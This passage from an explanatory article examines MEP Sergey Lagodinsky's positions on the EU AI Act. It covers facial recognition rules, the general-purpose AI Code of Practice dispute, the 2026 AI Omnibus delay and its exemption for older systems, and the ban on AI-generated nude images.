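| Facial recognition on recordings | Ban, except for serious crimes and with a judge's approval | Permitted as a high-risk use, with conditions |
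| Fundamental rights impact assessment | Nearly all organisations using high-risk systems | Mainly public bodies, providers of public services, and banks and insurers for certain decisions |
| Energy | Duty to reduce consumption and record it | Duty for model providers to document consumption; standards and voluntary codes for the rest |

In the press release, he spoke of "certain instances" of predictive policing and of assessments for "certain AI deployers", and both qualifications match the Act's text. The ban on predictive policing does not cover software that forecasts where crimes will happen, or systems that support a human assessment already based on verifiable facts. The Act also bans deducing a person's sexual orientation, race, religion or political opinions from biometric data, but the list does not include gender recognition, which he had opposed in June.

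The trilogues weakened the impact assessments considerably. Parliament's version would have required organisations to plan how to reduce the harm they foresaw and to involve representatives of the people affected. As Verfassungsblog noted, the final text requires them only to say what they will do if a risk materialises, and they no longer have to involve those representatives. Most private companies do not have to carry out an assessment. However, the original proposal had placed almost no duties on the users of AI systems, so the Greens could fairly count the remaining requirement as progress.

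The environmental duties are the weakest of the gains he named. *Künstliche Intelligenz ökologisch ausrichten* (2023), by the Öko-Institut, a German environmental research institute, had described Parliament's draft as a social and ecological turn in the law and its rules as practicable. The final Act sets no limit on energy use. Providers of general-purpose models must document a model's energy consumption but need not publish it, and the exemption for open models covers this documentation too. Van Sparrentak said in the March debate that she had wanted binding environmental standards.

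The Greens improved the Commission's proposal on facial recognition. The final text allows police to use live recognition to search for victims of certain crimes and missing people, to prevent a serious threat to life or a terrorist attack, and to find suspects in 16 kinds of serious crime, half as many as the Commission had proposed. A court or an independent authority must approve each use, though in urgent cases police may start first and must request approval within 24 hours. A country must also pass its own law before its police can use live recognition. The conditions for searching recorded images are looser. Biometric Update's *AI Act facial recognition loopholes are an ‘attack on civil rights’* reports that Svenja Hahn, the liberals' negotiator in IMCO, protested in January 2024 that police could run these searches without a court's approval and that the December agreement had not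 allowed this. In the final version police must request approval beforehand or within 48 hours, but they need none for the first identification of a suspect.

Lagodinsky told Parliament that "indiscriminate mass surveillance is no more possible". This is a defensible description of the law, because police may use live recognition only for the listed purposes and may not search recordings without a link to a crime or a missing person. Civil-society groups worried more about what the exceptions would lead to. AlgorithmWatch's *Offener Brief* (2024), an open letter to members of the German Bundestag on the day of the vote, warned that the exceptions invited governments across Europe to expand public surveillance. A system has to scan everyone in a crowd to find one suspect, and the cameras and software stay in place afterwards. The letter therefore appealed to the Bundestag, which could still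 forbid in Germany what the Act permits.

Industry's allies in Parliament criticised the Act for the opposite reason. Axel Voss, a German Christian Democrat and the EPP's negotiator in LIBE, said that Europe was protecting everything and everyone while missing out on innovation, and should not become the world's parking-ticket office. Hahn expected the remaining bureaucracy to burden small firms more than big technology companies. Lagodinsky ended his speech by calling for investment in AI "made in Europe".

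## What has he argued about AI law since the Act was passed?

The AI Act entered into force on 1 August 2024 but left many details to later documents. A Code of Practice was to explain how providers of general-purpose models could meet their duties, and technical standards were to do the same for high-risk systems. The Code appeared in July 2025, two months after its deadline. The standards fell so far behind that the EU postponed the rules that depended on them. Lagodinsky argued first that the Code departed from the law he had helped to negotiate, and later that the postponement would reward companies for selling risky systems early.

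### The Code of Practice

The Commission appointed independent experts to write the Code. Their third draft, published in March 2025, divided the risks of the most capable models into two lists. Providers would always have to assess four: large cyberattacks; chemical, biological and nuclear weapons; loss of human control over a model; and harmful manipulation. They could choose whether to assess others, including risks to fundamental rights and democracy.

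Lagodinsky and seven other negotiators of the Act objected in a letter to Henna Virkkunen, the Commission vice-president responsible for digital policy. Agence Europe's *Latest version of General Purpose AI Code of Practice* reported their alarm that assessing these risks was "suddenly entirely voluntary". The signatories came from four political groups and included Carme Artigas, who had negotiated for the Council as a Spanish minister. Axel Voss and Svenja Hahn also signed, although both had criticised the Act as a burden on business.

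The letter's argument depends on a distinction between two steps in the law. The first determines which models fall under the stricter rules, either because of their capabilities or because the Commission designates them on criteria such as size and number of users. The second determines what the provider of such a model must examine. At this second step, the Act's definition of systemic risk refers to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole.

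The signatories accused the drafters of confusing the two steps. They argued that a model may qualify because of its computing power, but its provider must then also examine whether it could discriminate against people or help someone manipulate an election. They compared this with the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, under which a platform qualifies as "very large" by its number of users and must then assess a range of risks, including risks to fundamental rights. They also argued on constitutional grounds that only the legislature may settle the essential rules of an EU law, so a code cannot narrow them. They asked Virkkunen to reject any version of the code that did so.

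The drafters could cite a part of the definition that the letter does not quote, which requires a systemic risk to be "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models. Much weaker models can also produce discriminatory text, so a provider could argue that this risk is not specific to the most capable ones. A model's effect on democracy is also harder for a laboratory to test than its usefulness in a cyberattack, because the effect depends largely on who uses the model and how. The signatories nevertheless had the better argument on the main point, because the Act's definition includes fundamental rights and its preamble mentions democratic processes and harmful bias. Their further claim, that a designated model's risks need no separate test of severity, is harder to reconcile with the definition, which also requires a significant impact.

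The final Code of 10 July 2025 partly met their demands. It kept the four risks that every signatory company must assess, but it also requires companies to look for other systemic risks and to consider fundamental rights and society as a whole in doing so. A company can still conclude that its model poses no systemic risk to democracy, but it can no longer skip the question. The letter may have contributed to this change, though civil-society groups had made the same demand.

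Lagodinsky wrote to Virkkunen again on 29 July, this time alone. Bertuzzi (2025) reports in *EU lawmaker slams AI Act’s code of practice over energy consumption 'loophole'* that he complained that a last-minute exemption violated the Act by letting companies avoid disclosing energy data. He asked the Commission to correct the problem when it assessed whether the Code was adequate.

He was probably referring to the form on which companies document their models, including the energy used in training. If a company cannot estimate this energy because its supplier of chips or computing services has not provided essential information, it may state what is missing instead of giving a figure. The Act itself requires the "known or estimated" energy consumption and allows companies to base an estimate on the computing resources they used, but it contains no exemption for missing information.

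Companies that rent computing power depend on the supplier for exact figures, but they know roughly how many chips they used and for how long, which is usually enough for an estimate. Lagodinsky's reading therefore fits the text better, although the question had limited practical importance because companies need not publish the figure. The Commission approved the Code on 1 August, three days after his letter, with the exemption still in it.

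### His draft on the AI Omnibus

On 19 November 2025 the Commission proposed the AI Omnibus. Its most important change was to postpone the rules for high-risk systems, most of which were due to apply from 2 August 2026. IMCO and LIBE again shared responsibility, and their rapporteurs were Arba Kokalari, a Swedish member of the EPP, and Michael McNamara, an Irish liberal. Kim van Sparrentak and Markéta Gregorová negotiated for the Greens. Lagodinsky's role was to draft JURI's opinion, which the two lead committees were free to ignore.

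He presented his draft on 2 February 2026. JURI adopted a much longer text on 24 February, by 18 votes to 6. The table compares the two texts. Its sources are the European Parliament's *Proyecto de opinión de la Comisión de Asuntos Jurídicos* (2026), which is the Spanish version of his draft, and the adopted opinion, which the European Parliament (2026) published with the lead committees' report.

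| Subject | Commission's proposal | Lagodinsky's draft | JURI's opinion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start of the high-risk rules | After a Commission decision, but no later than 2 December 2027 for listed uses and 2 August 2028 for products | Fixed on those two dates | Same dates, with 24 more months for micro-enterprises |
| High-risk systems already on the market | Exempt unless their design changes significantly; systems for public authorities comply by 2 August 2030 | All comply by 31 December 2030 | All comply by 31 August 2029 |
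| Registration of systems that providers judge not to be high-risk | Abolished | Kept | Kept |
| AI agents | No change | "Actions" added to the definition of an AI system | Definition unchanged; preamble says that agents are covered |
| Fake nude images | No ban | Ban on systems able to make sexualised material of people and so help spread it without consent | Ban on systems that can make sexual or nude content in violation of dignity or consent; separate ban for child sexual abuse material |
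| Staff training in AI | Authorities encourage it | Companies' legal duty kept | Authorities support it |

Lagodinsky's draft kept the Commission's explanation for the delay, which was that standards, guidance and national authorities were not ready. He did not oppose the delay itself but objected to its mechanism, under which the rules would start six or twelve months after the Commission declared that enough support was available. The Commission would have controlled the date, and companies could not have known it in advance. Fixed dates removed that uncertainty but also meant the rules could not start before the final deadline. To prevent another delay, he wanted to require the Commission to write its own technical specifications by 2 December 2027 if the standards were still missing.

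The Act lets providers decide for themselves that an AI system used in a sensitive field, such as hiring, poses no significant risk, but they must then enter it in a public EU database. The Commission proposed removing this registration requirement, which it considered a disproportionate burden because providers would still have to document their reasoning and show it to the authorities on request. Without registration, the public could not see which companies had exempted themselves, and an authority would have to know about a system before it could ask for the file. Lagodinsky deleted the Commission's change, and the committee agreed with him.

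The committee did not go as far as Lagodinsky wanted on AI agents. The Act defines an AI system as one that produces outputs "such as predictions, content, recommendations, or decisions". He proposed adding "actions", because agents can carry out operations in the real world quickly and with little human supervision. The committee instead put a clarification in the preamble, which helps courts interpret a law but creates no duties. It also added a passage leaving any special rules for more autonomous systems to a later review.

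The words "such as" suggest that the existing definition already covers most agents, so his amendment would mainly have removed doubt. There was reason for doubt, since Virkkunen's reply to a question from Lagodinsky left it unclear whether agents always count as AI systems, according to MLex's *EU Commission’s preliminary views on AI agents raise legal applicability question*. Neither his draft nor the March 2025 letter sets out a view on extreme risks from advanced AI, such as human extinction.

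The ban on fake nude images was a response to a scandal in which users had asked Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, to undress women in photographs. In his draft, Lagodinsky noted that it was uncertain whether the Act's existing bans covered such tools, and that the Commission had missed a deadline for reviewing the list of bans. His wording was too broad, as was the committee's. Many general image generators are technically able to produce sexualised pictures, and neither version specified whether good safeguards would keep a provider outside the ban.

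The committee also added provisions to the opinion that were not in Lagodinsky's draft. These exempted some systems that companies use only internally. They also allowed a provider to treat a system in a sensitive field as low-risk if a person meaningfully reviewed its results, which could have released many hiring and credit systems from the strictest rules. Another amendment moved machinery out of the group of products to which the Act applies directly. But the committee was stricter than Lagodinsky on deadlines. It gave older systems less time to comply and refused to give existing image and text generators extra time to mark their output as artificial.

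Lagodinsky voted for the whole package, as did members of the EPP, the Social Democrats, the liberals and the Left. He may not have supported every part, since a rapporteur must usually accept some defeats to get an opinion adopted.

Both versions list the same 15 organisations whose input he said he had used. Most are companies or business associations, including Volkswagen, Philips, OpenAI and Bitkom. Two exceptions are the German consumer federation vzbv and the Mozilla Foundation. The list doesn't show what each asked for or whether he agreed.

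### The argument about early marketing

By the end of March 2026, both the Council and Parliament had adopted negotiating positions that accepted the delay. In *EU's AI Act Delays Let High-Risk Systems Dodge Oversight* (Soares, 2026), published by Tech Policy Press on 2 April, Lagodinsky explained why he thought the delay could do lasting damage.

Lagodinsky objects to Article 111 of the Act, which exempts high-risk systems already on the market when the rules start to apply. The exemption ends if the provider significantly changes a system's design. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2030 in any case, but those sold to private companies have no such deadline. He called this "a loophole" and "a weak spot".

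Laura Caroli, who had also worked on the negotiations over the Act, gave hiring software as an example. If a company starts selling a program in November 2027 that ranks job applicants, the program does not have to meet the Act's requirements on data quality, logging or human oversight, and it may never have to if its design stays much the same. A competitor that launches a similar program in January 2028 must meet all of them. The delay moves the start of the rules by 16 months and permanently exempts many systems released in that time. Lagodinsky said the delay created "an incentive to put things on the market" early, especially the riskiest systems, because those have the most obligations.

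The Act he had helped to negotiate already contained the exemption, and the delay made it larger. The Commission had also proposed to clarify that selling one unit in time would exempt all later units of the same type, as long as the design remained unchanged.

It is less certain how many companies would take advantage of this. Bram Vranken of Corporate Europe Observatory, which monitors lobbying, shared Lagodinsky's concern but said only that some companies "might" do so. Providers update software often, and a major update could end the exemption. Many employers and banks may also prefer a product that meets the new rules, and data protection and anti-discrimination law apply to older systems as well. Still, Lagodinsky's draft had included a simple remedy by setting a final date for every older system to comply. According to Soares, the positions that Parliament and the Council took into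 the negotiations set no such date for private-sector systems.

The case for delay was mainly practical. Key standards were late, and many countries had not yet set up the authorities that would supervise the rules or the bodies that would check certain products. Standards turn general legal requirements, such as suitable data or adequate accuracy, into tests companies can carry out. A company that follows an approved standard can presume that it complies with the law. Without one, it would have to interpret the requirements itself and might later have to redesign its product. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the final text of the Omnibus, cites both delays and concludes that they made compliance more burdensome than expected. The European Parliament's *MEPs support postponement of certain rules on artificial intelligence* reports that the lead committees accepted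 the postponement because key standards were late.

These are good reasons for a later start, and Lagodinsky had accepted them in February, but they do not justify keeping a system sold during the delay exempt after the standards are ready.

### The dispute over product laws

Lagodinsky's other objection in April concerned products such as medical devices, toys and machines. The Act applies directly to high-risk AI in one group of products. It applies to a second group, which includes cars and aircraft, mostly through the laws on those products, and the EU must first add equivalent AI requirements to those laws. Moving a product from the first group to the second therefore removes direct duties until the EU updates the law on that product.

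Industry groups wanted to move more products because manufacturers already had to prove that their products were safe. They thought the Act made companies do the same work twice. The JURI amendment on machinery used this argument, citing the safety requirements for self-learning machines already in the Machinery Regulation.

Lagodinsky told Soares that such proposals were "very dangerous". He said existing product laws lacked safeguards designed for AI, so the change would amount to an exemption. He also doubted that it would simplify matters for companies, because a company working in several sectors would face different AI rules in each. McNamara acknowledged that overlapping rules were difficult for companies, but he too feared that the change would delay standards and amount to deregulation. Caroli described a doll with a chatbot that tells a child to do something harmful. She thought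 nobody could hold the manufacturer to account until the EU had added AI rules to the law on toys.

Lagodinsky's general claim is weakest for machinery, whose law already deals with some self-learning systems, and stronger for products whose safety rules mainly cover physical dangers. He was also arguing against a position that his own committee, JURI, had adopted under his name five weeks earlier, when it included the machinery amendment in its opinion.

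### The May deal and the final law

Negotiations on 29 April ended without an agreement after twelve hours, partly because of the question of product laws. In *EPP stalls AI Omnibus negotiations with far right* (2026), Greens/EFA blamed the EPP and Virkkunen, who had proposed a two-week break. Van Sparrentak spoke of a "German EPP coup" on behalf of technology lobbyists and a few German companies. Gregorová said that the EPP had put exemptions for industry ahead of the ban on fake nudes. This is one party's account of a private meeting, but Soares had also reported before the talks that industry wanted exemptions.

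The break was risky because the original rules would take effect on 2 August unless the new law was in force by then. As soon as the Commission published its proposal, Caroli warned in *First thoughts on the Digital Omnibus* (2025) that the old rules might apply for a few months before the postponement suspended them. She would have preferred the EU to pass the delay first and discuss the other changes afterwards.

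The negotiators reached a deal in the early hours of 7 May. The IMCO and LIBE committees approved it by 93 votes to 4, with 15 abstentions, according to Agence Europe's *Provisional agreement on ‘digital omnibus’ gets green light* (2026). Parliament approved it on 16 June. The law came into force on 27 July, six days before the deadline, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*.

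High-risk systems in listed fields such as employment, education and migration must comply from 2 December 2027, and those built into regulated products from 2 August 2028. Lagodinsky's draft set these dates, but the Commission had already proposed them as the latest possible dates, and the lead committees had also chosen to make them fixed. The law keeps the registration duty he had defended, but providers will have to enter less information. Companies must still take measures to support their staff's knowledge of AI, though this duty is weaker than the one he had tried to keep.

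He had less success with Article 111, where the exemption for older systems survived. *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, a summary by the law firm Cuatrecasas, describes a clarification of the exemption's scope.

As a compromise on product laws, the negotiators agreed that the Commission may limit particular duties under the Act where a product law already provides an equal level of protection. The law also narrows the definition of a safety component, so that AI intended only for convenience or better performance does not count as one. The compromise is more cautious than moving whole groups of products out of the Act's direct reach, but much will depend on how the Commission judges whether protection is equal. In its statement *AI Omnibus deal*, the digital-rights network EDRi urged Parliament and the Council to reject the agreement. EDRi argued that it delayed key protections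 before they had started to apply and set a dangerous precedent for other digital laws.

The ban on fake nudes is more precise than the one in Lagodinsky's draft. It covers systems intended to make realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent. It also covers other systems if such images are a foreseeable and reproducible result and the provider has not taken reasonable measures to prevent them. A general image generator with effective safeguards therefore remains legal, but a person who uses it to make such images breaks the law. The same rules apply to child sexual abuse material, regardless of consent. Both bans were set to start on 2 December 2026, according to *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*, a guide by Slovenia's communications regulator, AKOS.
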